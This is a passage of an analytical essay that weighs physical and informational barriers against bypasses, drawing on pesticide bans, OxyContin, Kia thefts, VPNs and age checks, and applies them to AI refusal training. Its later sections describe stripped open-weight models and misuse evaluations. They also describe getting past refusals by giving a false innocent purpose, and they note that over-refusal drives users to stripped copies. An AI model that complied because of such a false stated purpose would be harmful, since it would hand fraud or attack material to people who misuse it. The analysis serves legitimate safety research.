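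Unlike a smaller painkiller pack, a locked container does not reduce the amount at hand, so once it is open it does not reduce *h*, the harm of each act. It has to work by preventing the act, and a very short delay may not be enough for that, even when many people are acting on impulse.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can also remove its safeguards, though they may first need to download the means to do so.

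### Pesticide bans

A ban on the most toxic pesticides removes them from the farm, and bans have worked much better than locked storage, where people can still find the key. Steeg and colleagues report that in the better recent studies, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% after bans, and suicides by all methods fell by 7% to 45%. Bans also worked better than requiring buyers to have a licence.

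Sri Lanka, where the storage trial took place, banned its most toxic class of pesticides in stages between 1984 and 1995. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) used police records to show that suicides by self-poisoning, mostly with pesticides, fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Based on the paper's figures for self-poisoning as a share of all suicides, the total suicide rate fell from about 53 to 23.

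*An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides* described no compensating rise in other methods, but the longer record shows a small one. Deaths from the most common alternative method rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 by 2010–12. Even if that whole rise were substitution, it would offset only about a sixth of the fall in self-poisoning. Results were sometimes worse elsewhere. Steeg and colleagues mention a rise in one other method in India and some longer-term increases in Taiwan.

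The bans probably did not cause all of the decline in suicides. Suicide among Sri Lankans aged 17 to 25 began to fall in the early 1980s, at about the time of the first bans and long before the last. The study does not compare Sri Lanka with a similar country that had no bans. Pearson and colleagues cite an estimate that the regulations saved 93,000 lives over 20 years, which looks too high if some of the decline would have happened anyway.

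Still, the hospital records suggest that a ban can work even if people go on poisoning themselves, because more of them survive. Between 2004 and 2010, a period of further restrictions, admissions for poisoning of all kinds rose by about 40% among men and by more than half among women. Over the same years, the proportion of pesticide patients who died roughly halved.

In the notation above, *q* may have been quite high, but the ban succeeded because *r* was low. Someone who could not get a banned pesticide would often find a less toxic one in the same shed. The research that Pearson and colleagues cite found little if any effect on crop yields, so farmers lost little by the change.

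### OxyContin and heroin

Heroin was the easiest alternative for Americans who misused OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who tampered with the original pill could get the whole dose at once, which made it one of the country's most widely misused medicines. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a version that was much harder to tamper with. The price did not change, and there was no public notice, so users had little chance to stock up.

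*Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (Cicero and Ellis, 2015) reports a survey of 10,784 people who entered treatment for opioid addiction between 2009 and mid-2014. In early 2009, 45% had misused OxyContin in the past month. That share fell to 26% by late 2012 and then stopped falling.

In 2014, researchers asked 153 people who had misused the original OxyContin pill how they had responded to the reformulated version. A third kept using OxyContin, a third replaced it with other drugs, and 3% stopped taking drugs. The rest had not used OxyContin enough for the change to matter. Of the 37 people who clearly said what they had switched to, 26 named heroin, most often because it was cheaper and easier to find.

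The 3% probably understates how many people gave up, because the researchers recruited patients entering treatment. Someone who had lost interest in opioids in 2010 had little reason to be in a clinic in 2014.

Of the 88 people who had misused both versions, 34% said they had found a way to defeat the new pill's protection. One had researched it online and said it took time but worked. A larger group, 43%, had started swallowing the pill whole, which is less dangerous than injecting or inhaling it. The new pill therefore made misuse less harmful for some of the people it didn't stop.

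These interviews are too few and too selective to show what happened to deaths. A change that affects a whole country on one day also leaves no unaffected group for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed almost the same path in both groups. Afterwards, they rose fastest where misuse had been most common.

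Each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse due to the new pill led to an estimated 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Nationwide, that would account for up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, when they roughly tripled. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test to find the month when the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths most likely changed. It was August 2010 for oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin, and September for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downward turn in that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely cause.

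They also sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high or low before the change, taking high heroin deaths as a sign that the drug was easy to get. After the new pill arrived, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in three of the groups, but slightly faster in states where oxycodone use and heroin deaths had both been high. States with similarly high oxycodone use but low heroin deaths did significantly better. The same pill was on sale everywhere, so this is good evidence that a barrier's effect depends on how easy the alternative is to get.

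Evans and colleagues conclude that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented, but their evidence doesn't support such a precise claim. They could not detect a change in the national trend for heroin and opioid deaths combined, so the new pill could have made it modestly better or worse.

A barrier's benefit can be almost entirely offset even if few users switch. National surveys suggest that only a small minority of people who misuse painkillers ever try heroin. As an illustration, if 2% of the people deterred by a barrier moved to something 50 times as deadly, *qr* would equal 1 and the barrier would save nobody. A survey of how many people switch therefore cannot settle whether a barrier did any good.

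Some researchers doubt that the new pill was so important. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies in which the move from pills to heroin began before 2010. Heroin use among the patients in Cicero and Ellis's survey also kept rising after OxyContin misuse had levelled off. Alpert and colleagues reply that heroin deaths had risen only slightly before 2010, and that an earlier trend cannot explain such a sharp change. Probably heroin use was already growing because the drug was cheap, and the new pill sped up the shift. If so, the 80% figure is best treated as an upper limit.

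The new pill may also have had a slower benefit that these studies would miss. Some people who start by swallowing opioids later inject them. Cicero and Ellis could not tell whether the new pill made that less common, and any lives this saved would take years to appear in the death figures.

### Suppliers and organised attackers

People who had misused OxyContin could not get the old pill from another company, but illegal producers of methamphetamine can change how they work.

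American authorities have repeatedly tried to restrict methamphetamine by controlling the chemicals used to make it. In a 2009 paper, the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia examined a 1995 operation that shut down major suppliers of these chemicals. The price of methamphetamine rose sharply, and fewer users were hospitalised. But the price returned to its old level within months, and the other improvements faded more slowly. Alpert and colleagues, summarising later research on such controls, explain that producers switched from regulated ingredients to unregulated ones.

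With a pack limit or a steering lock, each person has to get past the obstacle, so the casual ones drop out. When the obstacle is in a producer's way, one producer who overcomes it restores the supply for every customer, including those who would have given up at the slightest difficulty, and the customers don't have to do anything. The obstacle's effect then depends on the skill of the best-organised supplier and the money at stake, not on how easily the typical user gives up.

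A barrier that lasts only months can still be worthwhile. People who stayed out of hospital in 1995 benefited, and a temporary shortage could give treatment services a chance to reach users. But an evaluation that stopped after the first few months would have made the operation look like a lasting success.

Airport metal detectors were meant to stop a much smaller group of people, some of them very determined. American airports began screening all passengers in 1973, after a wave of hijackings. In a 1993 paper on terrorism, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

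This is substitution rather than bypass. A political group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can seize a building instead of a plane. But many hijackers before 1973 just wanted to get to Cuba, and taking hostages in an office would not have got them there. The detectors probably stopped many of these people outright and redirected the political groups.

It is hard to say whether the change did more good than harm, because Enders and Sandler counted incidents, and some kinds of incident are more harmful than others. A hijacking can endanger a hundred or more people at once, though many hijackings of the period killed no one. An assassination usually has one target, whom the attacker intends to kill.

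## When a way round the barrier spreads

Each person has to get past most physical barriers for themselves. Someone who buys extra painkillers at a second shop, for example, doesn't make it easier for the next customer to do the same. A hole in a fence is an exception, because anyone can use it until somebody mends it. Knowledge of a way round a barrier can also help anyone, but nobody can take it back, and once one person has explained the method, telling a thousand others takes almost no effort.

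A bypass can spread in three stages:

1. Someone discovers it, which may take rare skill or a lot of luck.
2. Other people learn it, perhaps from a friend or a video. They have to follow instructions but don't need to understand them.
3. Someone packages it, for example as an app, so that users need no skill at all.

Suppose a bypass takes 100 hours to discover, an hour to learn from a tutorial and a minute to install as an app. If 10,000 people each had to discover it alone, they would need a million hours in total, and nearly all would give up. With the tutorial they would need about 10,000 hours, and with the app about 170.

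Learning and packaging both reduce *F*, the one-time effort of defeating a barrier. After packaging, *F* is almost as low for a beginner as for an expert, so the barrier no longer filters out casual actors for lack of skill. It still stops people who have never heard of the app, don't trust it or don't much want what the barrier blocks.

A copy of an AI model that someone else has already stripped of its refusals is a packaged bypass. Packaging a bypass makes the most difference when the whole act takes place on a computer. A car thief with perfect instructions still has to break into each car and risks getting caught each time.

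### Kia and Hyundai thefts

Kia and Hyundai kept selling cars without electronic immobilisers in the United States long after most other manufacturers had made them standard. Immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study of insurance claims.

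Thieves found an easy way to steal these cars, but at first the method spread only locally. *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) shows that thefts rose early in only three of 63 large cities (Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee), which suggests that thieves there learned from people they knew. In Milwaukee, thefts of the vulnerable models rose by more than 2,500%. Teenagers in the city began filming themselves stealing and driving the cars. Some of the videos were online by 2021, but they didn't reach a mass audience until June 2022.

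Rollins then compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other cars in the other 60 cities. Before June 2022 the two had moved in parallel. Over the next 15 months, Kia and Hyundai thefts were about 7.5 times as high as the earlier pattern predicted, or roughly 75 a month in an average city instead of 10. That comes to about 64,000 extra thefts.

The timing suggests that the videos caused the increase in thefts. Google searches for the videos' main hashtag jumped about a month before searches for Kia and Hyundai thefts, so people were looking for the videos before the thefts became news. The increase in thefts was also about 55% larger in cities whose residents had more Facebook friends in Milwaukee. These ties existed before the videos spread, although closely connected cities may also be alike in other ways.

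Most of the extra thefts do not seem to have come from existing thieves changing targets. Thefts of other makes did not fall, and in the more closely connected cities they rose a little. Other crime hardly changed, apart from vandalism. Arrests for car theft rose by about a third among people aged 18 to 25 in the more connected cities, relative to the less connected ones, but did not rise among people aged 31 to 35. The median age of people arrested for car theft had previously been 31. The arrest figures are noisy, but they suggest that the videos drew in young people who would not otherwise have stolen a car.

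The videos taught people how to steal a Kia and also made doing so a way to get attention online. Rollins cannot separate the two effects. A dull written manual with the same instructions might have led to far fewer thefts.

In the first half of 2020, Hyundais and Kias had about one theft claim a year for every 1,000 insured cars. By the second half of 2023 the rate had risen to 11.7, more than eight times the rate for other brands, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). These claims include stolen parts and belongings as well as whole cars.

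Fortune (2023) reported that Hyundai had tried to get TikTok and other platforms to take the videos down, but more kept appearing and new waves of thefts followed.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without the key. In data through the end of that year, the insurance researchers found 53% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars than for eligible cars without the upgrade, and 64% fewer thefts of the whole car. With another year of data, the differences shrank to 46% and 52%, partly because thieves had also begun to target cars without the upgrade less often.

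The upgrade is a fairly weak barrier. It works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and IIHS points out that many people use the switch on the door instead. In the later data, upgraded cars also had 50% more vandalism claims than those without it, probably because thieves broke in and damaged the car before finding that it would not start. Upgraded cars have a warning sticker on the window, but some thieves evidently did not read or believe it.

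By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible Hyundais were 71% below their mid-2023 peak. The upgrade cannot directly account for the whole fall. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that 41% of the eligible Hyundais in its records had received it, and 46% fewer thefts on 41% of the cars would reduce thefts overall by only about 19%. Even if about 60% of eligible cars had the upgrade by July 2024, as the companies estimated, the direct reduction would be about 28%.

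The rest must have other causes. Some of it is probably diffusion of benefits, since a thief who has failed to start two or three upgraded Kias may stop trying Kias altogether. The craze may also have faded. The insurance data can't separate these explanations. Thefts have still not returned to normal. ConsumerAffairs' *Car thefts down in U.S. as automakers strengthen anti-theft measures* reports that Hyundai and Kia thefts fell by 37.5% in 2024, but Strong's *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen* reports that the Hyundai Elantra was still the most-stolen vehicle in the country in 2025.

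So a widely known bypass can lose much of its effect if someone fixes the weakness it exploits. The fix succeeded here because the cars' owners wanted it, but people who download an AI model stripped of its safeguards have no reason to accept an update that would make it refuse again.

### Newly popular methods of suicide

Publicity can also spread knowledge of a method that no barrier restricted. *Suicide epidemics*, which traced the rise of gas suicide in England and Wales between the wars, also examined two later periods when a new method became popular. If every suicide by the new method had replaced one by another method, the first two columns below would roughly cancel out.

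| | New method | All other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, England and Wales, 1975–92 | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Women, England and Wales, 1975–92 | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Men, Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |
| Women, Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 |

*Change in annual deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 and over, from* Suicide epidemics.

Among men in England and Wales, the fall in suicides by other methods offset only about a quarter of the rise in suicides by the new one. Few women there used the new method, and suicide among women fell overall for other reasons. In Taiwan, the total suicide rate rose by 71% among men and 52% among women, mostly because of the new method.

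The new method in Taiwan may have replaced others that would have kept growing, although the figures look like strong evidence that it added deaths. Suicide there had been rising since 1992, seven years before the method appeared, and the total did not start rising any faster when it did. There was also a recession at the time. The researchers do not rule out replacement, but they think it less likely because the growth in other methods had already slowed in 1997, two years before the new method appeared.

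To estimate the total roughly, they assumed that 30% of the people who died by the new method would otherwise have lived. They took that share from the fall in British suicides after household gas became safe. It implies about 205 additional deaths a year in Taiwan, but the true figure could be well above or below that because the 30% is an assumption.

The study gives less direct evidence about publicity. It cites earlier work attributing the method's rapid spread in East Asia to heavy coverage in newspapers and online, but it did not measure coverage. Taiwanese men's use of the new method grew by about 40% a year, compared with 7% a year for the new method in England and Wales from 1975, before most people had the internet. Growth between the wars, before television, was about 11% a year, so the pace did not rise steadily as the media developed. Publicity can probably raise total deaths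 by making a method widely known, and the study recommends media guidelines for that reason, but these figures alone don't prove it.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block many piracy websites, which offer films and television programmes without the owners' permission. The blocks do not take the sites offline, so a user can still reach them with a VPN. Users can also go to a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or to another piracy site.

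*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of blocking. In May 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in Britain. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks applied to nearly everyone, so the researchers could not compare people with and without them. Instead they used browsing records for individuals or groups to see whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than light users did.

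| | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | More visits | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fewer visits to one kind, no fall in another | More visits | More visits |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fewer visits | No clear change | More visits |

*Summarised from Danaher and colleagues.*

Blocking The Pirate Bay mostly sent its users elsewhere. After each of the two larger rounds of blocking, the people affected used paid legal services 7% to 12% more than they otherwise would have. In 2014, some people who had not been using a legal service apparently subscribed to one.

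Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses one favourite piracy site probably already knows another that works, but someone who loses all of them at once has to search for new ones, which may be hard to use or full of malicious software. A legal service may then look like less trouble. Blocking many sites may also make people think the authorities have become stricter in general.

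Netflix arrived in Britain only in January 2012, and legal streaming became a more familiar choice over the next two years. Some of the better result in 2014 may be due to that rather than to the change in the number of sites. The 2013 result for legal services is also less certain than it appears, because it rests on only ten groups of users and is not statistically significant under a stricter test.

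Even so, research on other countries fits the explanation. Danaher and colleagues cite a study of a German site that only listed links to pirated films. When the authorities shut it down, several new link sites replaced it and people did not turn to legal services. The closure of Megaupload, which stored a huge amount of pirated material on its own computers, did increase legal sales of the biggest films. Replacing the stored films takes far more work than making a new list of links.

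A good alternative to what a barrier blocks is a problem only if the alternative is also harmful. When someone gives up piracy and subscribes to a legal service such as Netflix, the copyright owners lose nothing, so *r*, the relative harm of the replacement, is zero, and many people switching does no damage.

Nobody knows how long these gains last. Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each round, and according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, later research does not cover the longer term either.

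### A free way past Chinese censorship

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites with a system known as the Great Firewall. VPNs get past it and are not very expensive or very hard to find, yet few Chinese people use one regularly. This could mean that a little expense and trouble is enough to stop most people, or that most people don't want to visit the blocked sites.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving randomly chosen university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for getting past the censorship, and recording which foreign websites they visited. Nearly half never used the tool, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research centre at Stanford University, puts the share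 who used it for foreign news at under 5%.

For the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first by sending newsletters about foreign news sites and later by offering small payments for correct answers to news quizzes. The time these students spent on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and by the end of the experiment about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for a tool of their own.

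So the students really did lack interest, but that could change. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news because they had seen little of it. They doubt that fear of the government explains the low use, since a few months of newsletters and quizzes would not have removed that fear.

Information also spread modestly between students. If one student was reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. The researchers calculated that this was too little to inform the whole student population, given how few students had access before the experiment, but would have been enough if every student had received both the tool and the encouragement.

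Instagram users reacted very differently when the Chinese government blocked the site in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They already had a daily habit they wanted to keep. Political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied posts tagged with a location in mainland China and found that the number of people posting each day fell by 47%, so about half found a way to continue.

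The knowledge and the tools spread within hours. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in a day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that users of one forum at times posted several new VPN tutorials a minute. So some people learned from instructions, others installed a ready-made app, and many probably did both.

A VPN that reaches Instagram also reaches everything else the government has blocked. Hobbs and Roberts found a surge in new Chinese accounts on Twitter, which had been blocked since 2009. Most of the new users began by following entertainers, but some were soon discussing the Hong Kong protests. In APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts argues that small obstacles control information well in ordinary times but fail during crises and sudden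 disruptions. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that evasion also rose during that crisis, when people were following the news closely.

The students had a free tool and barely used it, while the Instagram users had to find one themselves and about half did. The groups differ in many ways, and some of the Instagram users may already have had a VPN. But the contrast suggests that once a bypass is easy, its use depends much more on how strongly people want what is blocked than on how much effort the bypass still takes.

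It also gives a reason not to put a weak barrier in front of popular, harmless things. When the Chinese government blocked people's access to their holiday photos, many learned a way round the block that also let them evade political censorship. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a model that refuses too many innocent requests. Some annoyed users would look for a copy with the safeguards removed, which would also answer harmful requests.

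### Age checks in the United States

Many people already want online pornography and use it often, unlike foreign news in Beijing. Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check their visitors' ages in January 2023, and 24 other states had similar laws in effect by June 2026. Pornhub and several other large sites responded by restricting access for adults as well as minors in most of those states.

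Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured how state age-verification laws affected Google searches. They compared each state that had a law with a mix of states that didn't, weighted to match its earlier search pattern. They published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient method afterwards. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, searches for the largest that didn't were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%.

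These percentages can't be added or subtracted, because each has a different starting point. A 24% rise in VPN searches could represent many more people than a 48% rise in searches for one website, or far fewer. Searches are also a poor guide to use, since someone may search for a VPN once and then use it every day for a year.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this problem by using records of individuals' online activity. They traced what happened to every 100 hours people had spent on the leading pornography sites before the restrictions.

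| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on pornography sites | 10 |

*From Brown and colleagues.*

Total viewing time fell by about 10%. The restrictions directly affected only 50 of the 100 hours. Of those 50, people kept 30 by using VPNs and 10 by moving to other sites. The remaining 10, a fifth of the affected time, disappeared. VPNs preserved three times as much viewing as moving did, although the search data might have suggested that people mostly moved.

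The figures measure hours rather than people, and a few heavy users can account for a large share of the hours. If light users gave up more readily, as a rule about casual actors would predict, the share of people who stopped was larger than the share of hours lost. The laws were meant to reduce how much pornography children saw, but the figures combine all ages, so they don't show how much less children saw.

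People who wanted a particular site could get round the barrier by installing a packaged bypass, and people who didn't care which site they used could go to one that had never put up a barrier. Blocking 53 piracy sites removed most of the familiar alternatives, but the American laws didn't affect sites that accounted for half of the audience's time.

### Age checks in Britain

Britain's age checks, compulsory since 25 July 2025, closed more of the routes. Most of the biggest sites introduced checks instead of leaving the country, so adults willing to prove their age can get in and have less reason to look for a bypass. Visits to popular sites still fell sharply as soon as the rules took effect, while VPN use surged, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. The fall is hard to interpret, because people who use a VPN to appear outside Britain drop out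 of the British count.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, provides the fullest evidence so far in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, which mainly covers the first six months. The ten most popular pornography sites now have checks, as do most of the top 100. According to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm RPC, people completed 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, a 23-fold increase.

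Ofcom used software to track the online activity of 8- to 14-year-olds and found that about 8% visited a pornography site. Half of those children reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom concludes that the checks are an effective deterrent.

That may be true, but the published figures don't establish it. They include no comparison with similar children before the checks, and some short visits would have happened anyway, such as when a child opened a site by accident. The tracking also couldn't record whether a child had seen pornography.

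One child accounted for more than half of the time that children in the study spent on these sites. Ofcom left that child out of the combined figures and discussed the case separately. That makes sense for describing a typical child, but it removes the kind of user whom a weak barrier is least likely to stop. The combined figures therefore show how the checks affected casual visitors but are little help in estimating total viewing.

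Knowing about a bypass does not always lead to using it. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports a survey in which 16% of children thought they could get round age checks, but 5% said they had. The questions were about online services in general, and some children may not have wanted to admit getting round a check. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, though VPNs have many other uses.

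Sites without age checks remain a gap, and half of the children who visited a pornography site reached at least one of them. Children need no VPN or instructions to reach these sites, and a search engine can list them alongside the sites that comply. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on making them harder to find. Someone turned away by one site would then have to work out where else to go. That kind of effort seems to be why blocking 53 piracy sites was more useful than blocking one.

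## Which of these mechanisms refusal training shares

Two people using the same open-weight model can face very different barriers, depending on whose copy they have, whereas everyone who visits a large pornography site in Britain faces much the same age check.

| User | What refusal training does | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the original model | Turns down some requests | Reword the request or get a stripped copy |
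| Downloads a stripped copy | Very little | One search and one download |
| Makes a stripped copy | Very little once the work is done | A one-time job for each new model |
| Uses an app or website built on either version | Depends on the version the operator chose | Find another service |

The first group is probably much larger than the second and third. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 models on the main website for sharing AI models that someone had apparently altered to weaken their safeguards. These had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, while a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million, and the site held over two million models. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one person may download it many times and one download can supply an app with thousands of users. Still, most people who download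 an open-weight model seem to get one with its refusals intact, so they encounter the barrier.

### What refusals change in the answers

Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 of the altered models and to five ordinary ones. The ordinary models answered 19.2% of the requests at least in part, and the altered models answered 80.0%. The gap was widest on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to write a phishing message. The ordinary models answered almost none of these, and the altered models answered more than three quarters.

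Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, ran a pilot test of 27 models in July 2026 and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Only 57% were full refusals. The models complied 17% of the time when the request came with an openly harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the same request came from someone claiming to be a researcher. Two models in the sample whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

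*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) tested 14 models, two of them stripped, on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Each test was a series of 12 questions that followed a crime from planning to evading detection. An AI grader scored every answer from 1 to 6, and a score of 4 or more meant a criminal could use the material immediately. The stripped models reached that score in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% for all 14 models together.

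| Test | Models with refusal training | Stripped models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 19% | 80% | Requests answered at least in part |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 17% to 42%, depending on stated purpose | 89% and 100% | Requests complied with |
| Mai and colleagues | 4% to 5% | 22.5% | Answers ready for a criminal to use |

*The range for Tech Against Terrorism includes its two stripped models. The 4% to 5% is a rough estimate from Mai and colleagues' figures, leaving out the stripped models.*

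In this test, the model that gave the most usable help with fraud had its safeguards removed and was small enough to run on a laptop. It outperformed much more capable closed models, so refusals limited help more than lack of capability did.

Refusals made less difference to information. Mai and colleagues also graded how far each answer went beyond what a person could find with a web search. On this measure, 10.7% of the stripped models' answers scored 4 or more, against 7.5% overall. The model with the highest predicted score was an ordinary one from the French company Mistral. Refusal training seems to hold back finished material, such as a scam script, more than it does facts.

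None of these tests isolates the effect of stripping well. Mai and colleagues did not test the original versions of their two stripped models, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the models. Sokhansanj had only five ordinary models for comparison, and one of them answered 39% of the requests.

The tests also measure models' answers rather than any resulting harm. A scam script harms nobody until someone uses it, and fraudsters wrote their own scripts long before AI. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find, and did not compare people working with and without a model. These results establish that refusal training has an effect, as premise 3 requires, but leave open whether it reduces harm.

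### A delay with nobody watching

Bridge barriers save lives partly because the delay gives a crisis time to pass or someone time to step in. A refusal also delays people, though usually not for long. The altered models in Sokhansanj's survey were most often about 16 gigabytes, which takes roughly 20 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection. That is longer than fetching the key to a pesticide box, and some crises ease in 20 minutes. But a person who rewords the request or opens a search engine waits only seconds.

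A bigger difference is that a bridge barrier blocks a means of suicide, while a refusal withholds only advice about it. A refusal doesn't hinder someone who already has a plan and the means to carry it out, so the comparison with means restriction is weak for suicide. It is stronger for acts that people wouldn't know how to carry out without help, but many of these take days or weeks to prepare, so a delay of minutes hardly matters.

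A refusal might still help by changing the conversation, as Miessler hoped when proposing that models ask the person what is going on. But some stripped models respond to a violent plan with cheerful enthusiasm, according to Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and spoke to NPR. Michigan Public reports that Hunter worries more about that encouragement than about the information, particularly for someone with no other social contact. If Hunter is right, a stripped model could do harm even to a person who learns nothing new from it. This is one expert's impression from demonstrations, and it doesn't show how often such encouragement leads anyone to act.

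The delay a barrier causes also helps less when nobody is there to step in, as patrols do on the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model on a home computer refuses a request, no one but the user knows about it.

A company that runs the original model on its own servers is in a better position because it can keep records, notice a customer who tries the same harmful request ten different ways, and close the account. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that catching misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. They add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. On such a service, refusals and monitoring can work together, much as a fence and a patrol do. This requires the operator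 to monitor use, and an operator that advertises a lack of restrictions has little reason to do so.

### A refusal as a warning

A refusal looks most like the warning pages that Prichard and colleagues tested. It interrupts the user with a message that the request is harmful, but leaves them free to carry on by another route. Those warnings worked even without a threat of arrest, so this mechanism could still work when someone runs a model at home, unmonitored.

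Prichard's participants, though, had clicked on an advertisement, perhaps idly. Someone who types a request for help with fraud has already put the intention into words and may be harder to deter. Refusals are most likely to work as warnings for curious or half-serious users of an original model. The effect is probably real for that group, but none of the tests above observed how people react to a refusal.

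Removing a model's refusals does not always remove its warnings. Mai and colleagues found that the stripped models often added disclaimers or ethical advice to harmful answers. When asked for backstories for fake dating profiles, one model helped but also recommended being honest. Ordinary models do something similar. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15% of responses opened with a refusal and then gave the full content. Such warnings probably do little, since the user already has the answer when they read them.

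### Effort and the nearest alternative

The easiest way past a refusal is to lie about the reason for asking. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, stating an innocent purpose more than doubled compliance. Mai and colleagues found that innocent-sounding questions raised scores by about one point on their six-point scale. Lying takes no download or technical skill, so even a user who has never heard of stripped models can try it. Unlike stripping, it has to be repeated, because each new request needs a new story and may still fail.

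Downloading or making a stripped copy is a one-time effort (*F* in the earlier notation), which soon becomes negligible for anyone with many requests. The barrier returns a little with each new model, because a user who wants the latest one has to strip it or wait for someone else to.

Small differences in effort seem to matter to people who want models without safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) found 1,643 public software projects built on such models. Of these, 43% mentioned a service that installs a model with a single command, and only 14% mentioned downloading from the main model-sharing site. 30% of the projects used one family of models, largely because that service offered it by default. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up when the installation service matured, several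 months before a new tool made removing safeguards much easier.

This is decent evidence that convenience affects use, but weaker evidence that refusals deter anyone, because most of it concerns which stripped model people chose rather than whether they gave up. Software projects of every kind may also have multiplied in those months because AI made programming easier.

Someone whose request is refused has alternatives close at hand, which is a problem for refusal training. Copies with the refusals removed are on the same website as the originals, and other models never had any refusals to remove. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was a basic Mistral model released without moderation. Ordinary models also differ in what they refuse. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models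 refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about matters such as keeping an operation secret.

The piracy studies suggest that blocking one source achieves little while familiar substitutes remain. If the same is true of AI models, most determined users who are refused by one developer's model will switch to another. Refusals would do more good if the other popular models refused the same things.

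### How stripped models spread

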